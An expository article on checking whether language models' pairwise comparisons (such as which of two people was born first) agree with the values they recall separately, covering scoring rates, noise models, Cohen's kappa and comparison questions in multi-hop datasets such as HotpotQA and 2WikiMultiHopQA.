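# Agreement between language models' comparisons and the values they recall separately

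## The three questions and how their answers are scored

Researchers can check a language model's comparisons against its own knowledge by asking it to compare two things, asking separately for the value of each, and seeing whether the answers fit together. The footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi will do as an example; El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, use them too. The three prompts are:

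- When was Cristiano born?
- When was Messi born?
- Is Cristiano older than Messi?

The right answers are 1985, 1987 and yes. A recall question asks for one person's birth year, and a comparison question asks which of two people is older. The implied comparison is the answer that follows from the two years the model recalls, since the person born earlier is older. Researchers count how often, over many pairs, the model's own comparison matches the implied one.

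Each prompt starts a new conversation. A model can use anything earlier in a conversation when it answers, so if the two years were already there, it could compare them without having to recall them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, ran a version of this check on political parties. They asked models which of four parties stresses an issue most and, separately, how strongly each party stresses it on a four-level scale. All 100 prompts were separate calls with no history, so any agreement between the answers had to come from the model itself.

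A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Many facts end up stored in the parameters as a result. A model answers from training when it uses only these parameters, without a web search or a document to consult. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, includes a recall test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so a model's training text probably included them.

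A model can also answer directly or write out its reasoning first. In a direct answer, it starts with "yes" or "Cristiano", so it has to do any recall of the years inside the network. With written reasoning, often called chain of thought, it can write down 1985 and 1987 and then compare them. These are different tests, and a study has to state which one it ran. Direct answers are more informative here because the model has no written years to compare.

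El-Shangiti and colleagues describe the obvious way to answer "Is Cristiano older than Messi?", which is to recall both birth years and compare them. If a model does this, its answer should match the birth years it gives when asked for them separately, except when it recalls a year differently from one prompt to the next.

### Accuracy, agreement and exact recall

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, ran the procedure on ten models and ten attributes, among them river length, building height and city population. They computed three rates:

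- Comparison accuracy (c) is the share of comparison questions that the model answers correctly. Lehmann and colleagues call it "pairwise accuracy".
- Implied accuracy (n) is the share of pairs for which the implied comparison is correct. Their name for it is "numerical accuracy".
- The agreement rate (a) is the share of pairs for which the model's comparison equals its implied comparison, whether or not either is correct. They call this "internal consistency".

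Numerical accuracy measures whether the two recalled numbers fall in the right order, so a model can score well on it even if all its numbers are somewhat off. A separate quantity, exact recall accuracy, is the share of recall questions that the model answers with the right value.

The people and answers in the following table are invented. The comparison question is "Who was born first?"

| Pair, with true birth years | Years the model recalls | Implied comparison | Model's own comparison | Do they agree? |
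|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler 1901, Boyd 1923 | 1901, 1923 | Adler (right) | Adler (right) | Yes |
| Costa 1934, Dunne 1951 | 1938, 1949 | Costa (right) | Costa (right) | Yes |
| Ekman 1880, Farr 1876 | 1880, 1883 | Ekman (wrong) | Ekman (wrong) | Yes |
| Grant 1912, Hale 1913 | 1914, 1913 | Hale (wrong) | Hale (wrong) | Yes |
| Ilic 1944, Jarvis 1940 | 1944, 1946 | Ilic (wrong) | Jarvis (right) | No |
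| Keller 1908, Lund 1895 | 1908, 1895 | Lund (right) | Keller (wrong) | No |

The model's own comparison is right for three of the six pairs, so comparison accuracy is 50%. The implied comparison is also right for three, so implied accuracy is 50% too. Agreement is higher, at four pairs of six, or 67%. Two of those four matches are shared mistakes: the years the model recalls make Farr younger than Ekman and Grant younger than Hale, and its own comparisons give the same wrong answers. By contrast, the model recalls both years exactly for Keller and Lund but still names the wrong person.

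Exact recall is 7 of 12 years, or 58%, and it poorly predicts whether the recalled years put a pair in the right order. For Costa and Dunne, both recalled years are wrong, but 1938 still comes before 1949, so the implied comparison is right. For Grant and Hale, one year is exact and the other is two years off, which reverses the order. The results differ because of the value gap, the distance between the two true values, which is 17 years for Costa and Dunne and one year for Grant and Hale. Tests of exact recall don't account for this gap. The grading rules in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so a birth year that is off by one counts as wrong, just as one off by forty does.

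A little arithmetic ties the rates together. Let r be the share of pairs for which the comparison and the implied comparison are both right. The share for which both are wrong is then 1 − c − n + r. With only two possible answers, the model agrees with itself exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = 1 − c − n + 2r.

In the table r is 2/6, so the agreement rate is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 4/6, or 67%. The two accuracies do not determine r, but they limit the agreement rate to between |c + n − 1| and 1 − |c − n|. When both accuracies are 50%, agreement can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. When comparison accuracy is 60% and implied accuracy is 80%, agreement must be between 40% and 80%. Full agreement is possible only when the accuracies are equal, and even then it is not guaranteed. Lehmann and colleagues found a gap, with the recalled values more accurate, so some disagreement was inevitable.

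Agreement also differs from accuracy in that researchers can measure it without true values, even where none exist. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for each of two flights. In another prompt, they asked how much the price of one flight would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two. Once adjusted for the listed prices, the difference between the two amounts should equal the stated change. Ford and colleagues stress that this measures internal coherence, not whether the amounts are right for the person described.

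### Decisions that change the rates

Two studies can put the same three questions to the same model and report different rates, because several choices in the scoring are open.

If a model gives the same value for both items, such as 1986 for both footballers, its recalled values imply no comparison for its direct answer to match. Ties in the true values are easy to avoid by choosing pairs that differ by a minimum amount. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on thousands of yes/no comparisons, required at least two years between release dates and five between ages. Ties in the recalled values can still occur, and coarser answers produce more of them. Attia and Chudziak, whose scale had only four levels, dropped every case in which a model had put all the parties on one level. Where several parties shared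 the top level, they used a lenient rule and counted the model's comparison as a match if it named any of them. Counting ties as matches raises agreement and counting them as mismatches lowers it, so a reader needs to know how many there were.

Refusals raise a similar problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a recall test, has a separate grade for questions that a model did not attempt, which includes replies that offer several candidates without settling on one. In a yes/no comparison, a refusal can be mistaken for an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed their automatic grader to treat replies like "No, I cannot verify" as unknown, because the "no" in them doesn't compare the two values.

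Lehmann and colleagues removed every sample that lacked a valid answer to either kind of question, so all three rates cover the same samples. This removed 2% of the samples or less for seven of their ten models, but for Llama3-8B it removed 11% on average and nearly half on the worst attribute. Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. When given the option to answer "unknown", Claude Sonnet declined 54% of Attia and Chudziak's rating questions and Mistral Large about 1%. If missing answers are simply dropped, a model that declines often is checked mostly on facts for which its confidence is high, and its agreement rate is hard to compare with that of a model that always answers, even when its confidence is low.

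A person or, more often, a program also has to extract the answer from the model's text. Attia and Chudziak had models finish with a tagged line naming the party, and agreement about the top party was 86.2%. They then ran the prompts without the tagged line and used a program that searched the prose for a superlative and took the nearest party name. Agreement fell to 58.0%. In about a quarter of the replies, the program picked the same party as stressing the issue both most and least, which is impossible, so much of the apparent self-contradiction came from errors in extracting the answers. When Lehmann and colleagues asked a model for one number, it sometimes gave several, such as a population and the year it referred to. Their program kept whichever number was closest to the true value. This is practical, but it uses the answer key to choose the model's answer, which biases implied accuracy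 upward wherever it applies.

Then there is the phrasing of the comparison. A comparison question has two possible answers, and a coin flip gets half of them right; *The FACTS Leaderboard* leaves yes/no questions out of its recall test for that reason. A study of comparisons cannot leave them out, but it can stop a fixed habit from passing for knowledge by asking about each pair in all four forms:

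- Is Cristiano older than Messi?
- Is Messi older than Cristiano?
- Is Cristiano younger than Messi?
- Is Messi younger than Cristiano?

Two of these have the answer yes and two have the answer no, so a model that always answers "yes" scores exactly 50%. Arcuschin and colleagues built their questions on this pattern. Lehmann and colleagues asked which of the two things has more or less of the attribute. They used three "more" wordings and three "less" wordings, each with both orders of the names, for a total of 12 prompts per pair. Each prompt counts separately, so a model that gets 6 of the 12 right has an accuracy of 50% on that pair. A majority vote over the 12 would be another option, but it would hide inconsistency between the model's answers.

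Small changes in wording can have a large effect on accuracy. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried ten versions of the birth comparison on Llama 3 8B, such as "Was X born prior to Y?" and "Is X senior to Y?", and accuracy ranged from 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, to 75.6%. A study that used only one wording could have reported either result. Accuracy on recall questions varied less, from 66.0% to 72.3% over ten wordings, but the year a model recalls still depends partly on how the question is worded. Lehmann and colleagues asked for each value in three wordings and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

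Finally, all three questions have to be about the same attribute. When said of people who have died, "older" can mean born earlier or having lived longer, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat "born earlier" and "older at their time of death" as separate attributes. In Lehmann and colleagues' city questions, the recall prompts ask for a city's population including its metropolitan area, but the comparison prompts ask only which city has the larger population. A model that takes the comparison to exclude metropolitan areas could answer all three questions correctly and still be counted as disagreeing with itself.

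A mismatch between the questions and the answer key lowers both accuracies but leaves the agreement rate unchanged. Attia and Chudziak found that one category in their data, "Economic Goals", covers only general statements that fit no more specific category, so parties with detailed economic programmes score low on it. Every model rated the issue a top priority for such parties. They excluded the category from their main results.

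## How much agreement noisy recall would produce

A model that compares two values by recalling both can still contradict the values it gives separately. If it recalls Messi's birth year as 1987 in one prompt and 1984 in another, its comparison with Cristiano Ronaldo, who was born in 1985, may not match the years it gives separately. An agreement rate of 70% could therefore mean that the model does not use the values in its comparisons, or that it uses them but recalls them unreliably. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much agreement unreliable recall would produce. These expected rates are calculated from the definitions and assumptions about error, not measured in any model.

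### The range the two accuracies allow

Suppose a model's own comparison is right for 75 pairs out of 100 and the implied comparison is right for 85, so c = 0.75 and n = 0.85. Agreement is highest when the mistakes overlap as much as possible. The 15 pairs with a wrong implied comparison are then all among the 25 the model compares wrongly, so the two answers differ only on the other 10 and agreement is 90%. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes never fall on the same pair, because the answers then differ on 15 + 25 = 40 pairs and agreement is 60%.

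The general limits on agreement, |c + n − 1| and 1 − |c − n|, come from the same two extremes. The share of pairs for which both answers are right, r, is at most the smaller of c and n, and at least the larger of c + n − 1 and zero. Putting these bounds into a = 1 − c − n + 2r gives the limits.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived the same limits for people and image-recognition networks that classify the same pictures. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, applied the reasoning to language models and compressed copies of them. They note that if a model and its copy are both 60% accurate, they can both be correct on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. If each question had only two possible answers, the model and its copy would agree on anywhere from 20% to 100% of them.

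The agreement rate lies between these limits if the mistakes are independent, meaning that a wrong comparison makes a wrong implied comparison neither more nor less likely. The two answers are then both right with probability cn and both wrong with probability (1 − c)(1 − n). In the example, agreement is 0.6375 + 0.0375 = 0.675, or 67.5%.

Two observers who are both highly accurate will often agree even if their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives 90.5% as the expected agreement between two such observers who are each right 95% of the time. A 90% agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both accuracies.

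### Recall as the true value plus an error

The accuracies only set a range of possible agreement rates. Calculating an expected rate also requires an account of how the mistakes arise, and Thurstone's 1927 psychology paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, provides a suitable one. People who compare the same two weights or handwriting samples several times do not always give the same answer. Thurstone explained this by supposing that the perceived value of each item varies from one occasion to the next.

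We can treat the year a model recalls as the true year plus an error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 5 years, about two thirds of the recalled years are within 5 years of the truth.

Now take two people born d years apart. The implied comparison is wrong when the errors reverse their order. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, because their variances add, so the implied comparison is right with probability

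p = Φ(d/(σ√2)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. Thurstone's simplest case, in which both values fluctuate equally and independently, contains the same √2.

The expected agreement depends on which values the model uses for its comparison. If it recalls both years again, with new errors of the same size, its comparison is also right with probability p, and the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If it uses the same years both times, agreement is 100%, even if those years are wrong. Part of each error may also be stable while the rest changes from prompt to prompt. The table gives the results for σ = 5 years.

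| Value gap | Implied comparison right (p) | Agreement, all errors fresh | Agreement, half the error variance stable | Agreement, same errors both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| 5 years | 76% | 64% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 years | 92% | 86% | 89% | 100% |
| 20 years | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |

A model that recalls and compares on every single question can thus disagree with itself on almost half of the pairs born a year apart. For pairs born 20 years apart, it should almost never do so. (The formula treats years as continuous. With whole years, about 6% of the pairs one year apart would also end in a tie between the recalled values.)

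Errors that stay the same across prompts lower accuracy but not agreement. A model that always puts Boyd's birth in 1930 instead of 1923 can use the same wrong year when it makes the comparison. Predicting the agreement rate therefore requires knowing how much the recalled values change from one prompt to the next, not just how inaccurate they are.

### How much recalled numbers change with the wording

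The numbers a model recalls vary even when generation isn't random. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one, often at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Lehmann and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Repeating a prompt word for word should then give the same number, so differences between recalled numbers have to come from the wording.

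They measured these differences across their three wordings of each recall question, such as "What is the length of the river in km?" and "How many kilometers long is the river?" For each item, they divided the standard deviation of the three answers by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. Identical answers give a coefficient of 0. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 408, so their coefficient is about 0.4. Larger models generally had smaller coefficients.

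Part of the measured spread comes from missing answers. When a model gave no number for one wording, Lehmann and colleagues entered a zero. Two answers of 1,000 and one missing answer then give a coefficient of variation of 0.71, even though the two numbers the model gave were identical. This matters most for models that often fail to give a number, such as Llama3-8B.

Under the noisy-recall model, the effect of a given spread on agreement depends on how far apart the two values are. Suppose a model's recalled river lengths have a coefficient of variation of 0.2, with an independent error each time it recalls a length. For rivers of 1,000 and 1,100 km, the standard deviations are 200 and 220 km, and the standard deviation of their difference is about 297 km. The recalled lengths then imply the right comparison 63% of the time and agree with the model's direct comparison 53% of the time. For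 rivers of 1,000 and 3,000 km, agreement is 99.8%.

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of seven models by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, and Llama 3 8B from 77.8% to 71.4%. Accuracy understates the instability, because an answer can change from one wrong number to another and count as wrong both times. The study therefore also counts changes in the numbers. These changes matter for comparisons because two different wrong birth years for the same person can make that person older than someone else in one case and younger in the other.

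A comparison question is in effect another wording of the recall question. It contains two names instead of one and does not ask for a number, so there is no reason to expect the model to compare exactly the values it gives when asked directly.

### Why the two accuracies can differ

So far the recalled values and the values behind the comparison have been equally noisy, which makes the two accuracies equal, but the noise can differ. Lehmann and colleagues kept the number recalled with the most confidence out of three, which may have selected less noisy values, and a comparison prompt has no such selection step. Suppose this reduces σ to 3 years for the recalled values while it stays at 5 for the comparison. At a value gap of 5 years, implied accuracy is then 88%, comparison accuracy is 76%, and agreement is 70% if the errors are independent. The comparisons are less accurate than those implied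 by the recalled values, even though the model in this example always compares by recalling both values.

A model's comparisons can also be more accurate than those implied by its separately recalled values. A network may store several pieces of information that bear on the same value. For example, a person's birth year, their age when they won a prize and the year they left school all help to date their birth. A recall question might draw on just one of these pieces while a comparison pools several. If a comparison averages four pieces for each value, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 5 years, the standard deviation for each value falls to 2.5 years. At a gap of 5 years, the comparison is then right with probability Φ(5/(2.5√2)), or 92%, against 76% for the implied comparison.

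Pooling four traces makes the comparison more accurate but does not make it agree fully with the recalled values. If the comparison is right 92% of the time and the recalled values give the right order 76% of the time, the two can agree at most 84% of the time. Agreement is about 78% if recall uses one of the same four traces and about 72% if it uses a fifth, independent one. Pooling also helps less when the traces are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because several traces derive from one mistaken web page, averaging four of them raises accuracy only to 81%.

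People's estimates show a similar effect. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler, who asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart, which made them more independent.

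Averaging also improves language models' estimates. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave eight estimation problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 960 prompts. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the error, as did averaging across models. The average error, as a percentage of the true value, fell by up to 37 percentage points.

Several estimates in one reply differ from estimates in separate replies, because the model produces each one with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives an example in which a model estimated a probability at 2% when asked once. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. In Jhang's experiments, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error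 on one set of probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. All of this concerns averaging answers that a model has already written. It doesn't show whether a network pools traces internally when it compares, and the calculation shows only that such pooling could help.

Comparisons could also be more accurate than separate recall if the two errors in one judgment are correlated, which Thurstone's general formula allows. Someone in a generous mood may rate two handwriting samples too highly, but the shared error cancels when they compare the samples. The same could happen when two names appear in one prompt, whereas separate recall prompts cannot share an error that arises anew in each prompt. For example, a model comparing two members of the same band might date both a few years too late without changing their order. With σ = 5, a gap of 5 years and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors,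 the comparison is right 84% of the time, up from 76% with uncorrelated errors.

### A model that always picks the first name

A model could instead use no values and always name whoever comes first in the question. Asked "Who was born first, Adler or Boyd?", it would answer Adler, and with the names swapped it would answer Boyd. Exactly one of these answers matches the order of the birth years it recalls, whatever those years are. Agreement is therefore 50% if a study asks about every pair in both orders, as Lehmann and colleagues did.

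Results from only one order can be badly misleading. If the older person always came first, this model would have a comparison accuracy of 100%, so its agreement rate would equal its implied accuracy. With an implied accuracy of 85%, it would show 85% agreement without using any birth years in its comparisons.

Even when the model is asked about each pair in both orders, the overall agreement rate may not reveal a habit of choosing by position on close pairs, because the habit produces 50% agreement there and fresh recall errors produce 51%. Comparing the answers to the two orders distinguishes them. With the habit, the model changes its choice on every pair when the names swap places, while fresh errors make it change on about 49% of pairs with a gap of one year.

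### Checks that separate noise from other causes

The most direct check is to ask the recall questions twice, in different words, and count how often the two rounds put a pair in the same order. The wording has to differ because, under greedy decoding, an identical prompt would return an identical number. If the model's comparisons match the recalled values for only 70% of pairs, noisy recall is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch when the two rounds agree on 95% of pairs, but it is enough to explain the mismatch when they also agree on only 70%.

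The rate from re-asking is a ceiling only for a model that compares values as noisy as the ones it recalls. In the pooling example, the pooled comparison would exceed it, matching a recall round for 72% or more of pairs, while two recall rounds that each used a single fresh trace would match each other for 64%.

Researchers can also report agreement separately for each range of value gaps. With noisy recall, agreement should be near 50% for close pairs and near 100% for distant ones, whereas a habit of picking the item named first keeps it at 50% at every gap. If a model follows that habit on 40% of questions and compares recalled values on the rest, agreement would level off at 80% as the gap grows, since it matches on half of the 40% and nearly all of the other 60%. Distant pairs are therefore the most informative. Lehmann and colleagues found that recalled values were further apart when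 comparisons followed those values than when they followed surface cues, though there was hardly any difference in the smallest models.

An overall average mixes these ranges. With σ = 5 and fresh errors, the same model would show 75% agreement on a dataset split evenly between one-year and twenty-year gaps, and 99.5% on a dataset with only twenty-year gaps.

A different approach is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, does this. In the form that Geirhos and colleagues use, it compares the observed agreement with the rate e that independent mistakes would give:

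κ = (a − e)/(1 − e), where e = cn + (1 − c)(1 − n).

Kappa is 1 when the answers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, and negative when they agree less often. In the first example, where e is 0.675, an agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.38. Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to show that image-recognition networks made errors on largely the same pictures. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero in two of their experiments.

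Researchers can also calculate kappa from the names chosen instead of from whether each choice is right. If they ask about every pair in both orders, the chance rate is then 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1, so the same 80% agreement gives 0.60. This version counts the agreement that occurs because both answers are accurate, which the right-or-wrong version removes. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which version they used.

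*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when the two accuracies differ substantially. Its maximum is 0.69 when c = 0.75 and n = 0.85, and 0.42 when c = 0.60 and n = 0.85. Kappa is undefined when both accuracies are 100% and unstable when both are close to 100%. If both are 98%, one extra disagreement in 100 pairs lowers kappa by about 0.26.

A model may be recalling both values and comparing them even if kappa is zero. Among pairs with the same value gap, a model that recalls both values afresh each time makes independent mistakes, so its kappa is zero by construction. Pooling the one-year and twenty-year pairs raises kappa to 0.28, but only because the model's direct comparison and the order implied by its recalled values are both less accurate on close pairs. The remedy is to calculate kappa within each range of gaps and compare it with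 the kappa between two rounds of recall.

A high kappa also does not prove that the model used the recalled values. Geirhos and colleagues stress that making similar errors is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. A language model might overestimate the populations of famous cities when asked for a number and also pick the more famous city when asked to compare two. Its mistakes would then coincide even if it never used either population in the comparison.

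Finally, a study can keep only the pairs for which the model recalls both values correctly. The comparison implied by those values is then always right, so agreement equals comparison accuracy, and any wrong comparison contradicts values the model recalled. Kappa is uninformative here because e also equals comparison accuracy, which makes kappa zero whenever any comparison is wrong.

One correct answer per person is a weak filter, because some correct answers are lucky. With σ = 5 years, an error rounds to zero about 8% of the time, and the model may get the year wrong on the next recall. Requiring the right year in three different wordings reduces the chance of such luck to about 1 in 2,000, provided the errors are independent. The stricter filter leaves fewer pairs, probably involving better-known people, so a rate measured on them may not hold for people the model knows less about.

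## Comparison questions in multi-hop datasets

Comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, X or Y?", are one kind of multi-hop question, which requires combining two or more separate facts to answer. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of comparison questions since 2018, mainly to test how well models combine information from several texts. Most studies that use these questions report only how often the final answer is right. A few also ask for the underlying facts separately, which comes close to measuring whether a model's comparisons agree with the values it recalls.

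### HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA

*HotpotQA* (2018) introduced comparison questions to test whether systems could extract properties of things from text and compare them. Crowd workers wrote the dataset's approximately 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. One of them, quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), is "Which magazine was started first Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?" According to *Reasoning Circuits* (2022), workers wrote questions like this after receiving passages about two similar things, such as two musicians or two plants, and choosing a quality to compare. Three quarters of the dataset consists of bridge questions, which lead from one fact to the next, such as a question about the city of the university where a named psychologist taught.

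The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. For the magazines, these sentences should contain both founding years, but the dataset doesn't list the years as separate values that a program could use to check a model's answers.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, generated by a program. The program used Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of an entity, a property and a value. To make a comparison question, it picked two random entities of the same type, found a property that both have, checked that each value appears in the entity's Wikipedia article, and filled in a template. This produced questions like "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" Of the 192,606 questions, 57,989 are comparison questions.

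Another 40,160 are bridge-comparison questions, which do not name the people to compare. *Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example "Which film has the director born first, Gopalapuranam or Here is the Beauty?" It splits into four recall questions:

- Who directed Gopalapuranam? (K. K. Haridas)
- Who directed Here is the Beauty?
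- When was K. K. Haridas born?
- When was the other director born?

A model then has to compare the two dates and name the film that goes with the earlier one. The question about Einstein and Lincoln needs only two recall questions, one for each birth date.

2WikiMultiHopQA stores the triples behind each question as evidence. For Einstein and Lincoln, the triples give birth dates in 1879 and 1809, so a researcher can score each recalled year, work out the right comparison and calculate the value gap of 70 years. For a bridge-comparison question, the triples also name the directors, so a researcher can tell a wrong director from a wrong birth date. However, when Ho and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand, they found eight with a mismatch between the article and the triple.

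### How many comparison questions need both facts

A question that names two things doesn't always require a fact about each. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, used rules to sort HotpotQA's comparison questions by what they require. They then tested a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine facts from different paragraphs.

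| What the question requires | Share | Example | Score of the one-paragraph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 45% | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 54.5 |
| One or both, depending on the context | 36% | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 56.2 |
| One fact | 17% | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 70.5 |

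The rules could not sort the remaining 2%. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 100. Min and colleagues describe the model's results on the first two groups as near chance. Only 27 of the 100 bridge questions they checked by hand required combining facts, so comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph.

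All date comparisons are in the group that needs both facts, and Ho and colleagues left out templates of the other two kinds when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA. But a model can often guess well from one fact. If it can recall only that Conan Doyle was born in 1859, it can guess that a writer it has no information about was born later, because most writers with a Wikipedia article probably were. Such a guess would usually match the implied comparison even though the model used only one of the two values.

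### Asking for the parts separately

In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions. They put the whole question and both sub-questions to three systems of the time, all of which read supplied passages. In their example, the whole question asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked separately for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

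Tang and colleagues found that systems got at least one part wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly, depending on the system. Their counts give 38% to 49% under a looser rule that forgives small differences in wording. They also found that the words around the answer in the passage often resembled the second part of the question, so a system could find "1999" near "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the film.

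The opposite failure was rarer. When a system had both parts right, it got the whole question wrong 9% to 18% of the time. But all 1,000 questions are bridge questions, so these results do not cover comparison questions.

Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, did cover them. They took questions about dates from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and added questions about each step, producing a dataset called HieraDate with 549 main questions in its test set. For "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?", the added questions are:

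- What is the birth date of George Washington?
- When was Lawrence Washington born?
- Does February 22, 1732 come before 1718?
- Does February 22, 1732 come after 1718?
- Who was born later, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?

The two questions about birth dates are recall questions, except that the system can read the dates in the supplied passages. The next two test only the comparison step, and the last reverses the original question.

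HGN, a system built for HotpotQA, got 94.6% of the dates right but only 66.9% of the main questions. It scored 53.1% on the comparison step, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it had not been trained on questions in that form. After Ho and colleagues trained it on HieraDate, it got every comparison step and 96.1% of the dates right, but only 78.9% of the main questions.

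Ho and colleagues report a rate for each kind of question and not how often a system's comparison matched its own dates, but the rates set limits on agreement. About a fifth of the main questions ask who lived longer, which requires subtracting dates. On the others, the trained HGN gave 97.3% of the dates correctly. Each of these questions involves two dates, so both were right for at least 94.6% of them, and implied accuracy was at least that high. Comparison accuracy was 81.2%, so agreement was at most 87%. (This assumes that every answer scored as wrong named the wrong person. If some answers only had an incomplete name, the limit is higher.)

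A second system, NumNet+, was about as accurate on the dates after training (97.2%) but answered 98.8% of the same main questions correctly. By the same reasoning, its agreement was at least 93%. Accuracy on the dates alone therefore does not determine how well a system's comparisons fit them.

A system can answer a comparison question correctly but get its sub-questions wrong. Before training on HieraDate, one system correctly answered that the politician Ross Story died later than the film producer Oliver A. Unger. Asked for the dates, it gave 9 May 1991 for both men, which is right only for Story and would mean that neither died later. In another case, a system correctly answered that Willem van Haecht (died 1637) died before Lotte Backes (died 1990). It then answered "yes" both when asked whether the 1990 date comes before the 1637 date and when asked whether it comes after.

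### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model answers incorrectly among those whose parts it answers correctly. They measured it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again in models from 2024 and early 2025, without supplying passages. One of their tasks goes from a film to its director to the director's birth year, as from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942. Averaged over four other tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. None of their 18 tasks compares two things. The film task covers only half of a bridge-comparison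 question because it involves one director instead of two.

The same definition works for comparison questions. The gap is the rate at which a model's comparisons disagree with the values it recalls, among pairs for which it recalls both values correctly.

The same gap means different things for the two types of question, though, because guessing works much better on a comparison. A model that cannot combine the two steps of a chained question will rarely guess the right birth year, so its gap is close to 100%. On comparison questions, the gap is only about 50% for a model that cannot compare two values, since it still picks the right one half the time. A model with a gap of 39% on chained questions gets most of them right, but the same gap on comparison questions would mean that it guesses on about 78% of them, if it always compares correctly on the rest.

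The steps of a chained question must also be done in order, because a model can't look up a director's birth year until it knows who the director is. In a comparison question, neither recall depends on the other. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) points out that the terms in such a question are often enough to find all the facts.

How well a model answers a chained question depends heavily on the kind of fact that links its two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The models had to answer without writing down the year. A model could get this right simply because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together,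 and Yang and colleagues found Press and colleagues' questions prone to this kind of shortcut. They therefore kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. The best models, on questions for which they knew both facts, answered about 80% correctly when the linking fact was a country and about 5% when it was a year.

That result may not extend to models comparing birth years without written reasoning, because a comparison requires less precision. A model needs the exact year to find out who hosted the Olympics in someone's birth year, but a rough idea of the decade is enough to order two people born 30 years apart.

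### Recent results by question type

Two recent studies report separate figures for comparison and bridge-comparison questions. The question type with the higher figure in one study has the lower figure in the other. Neither study's figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

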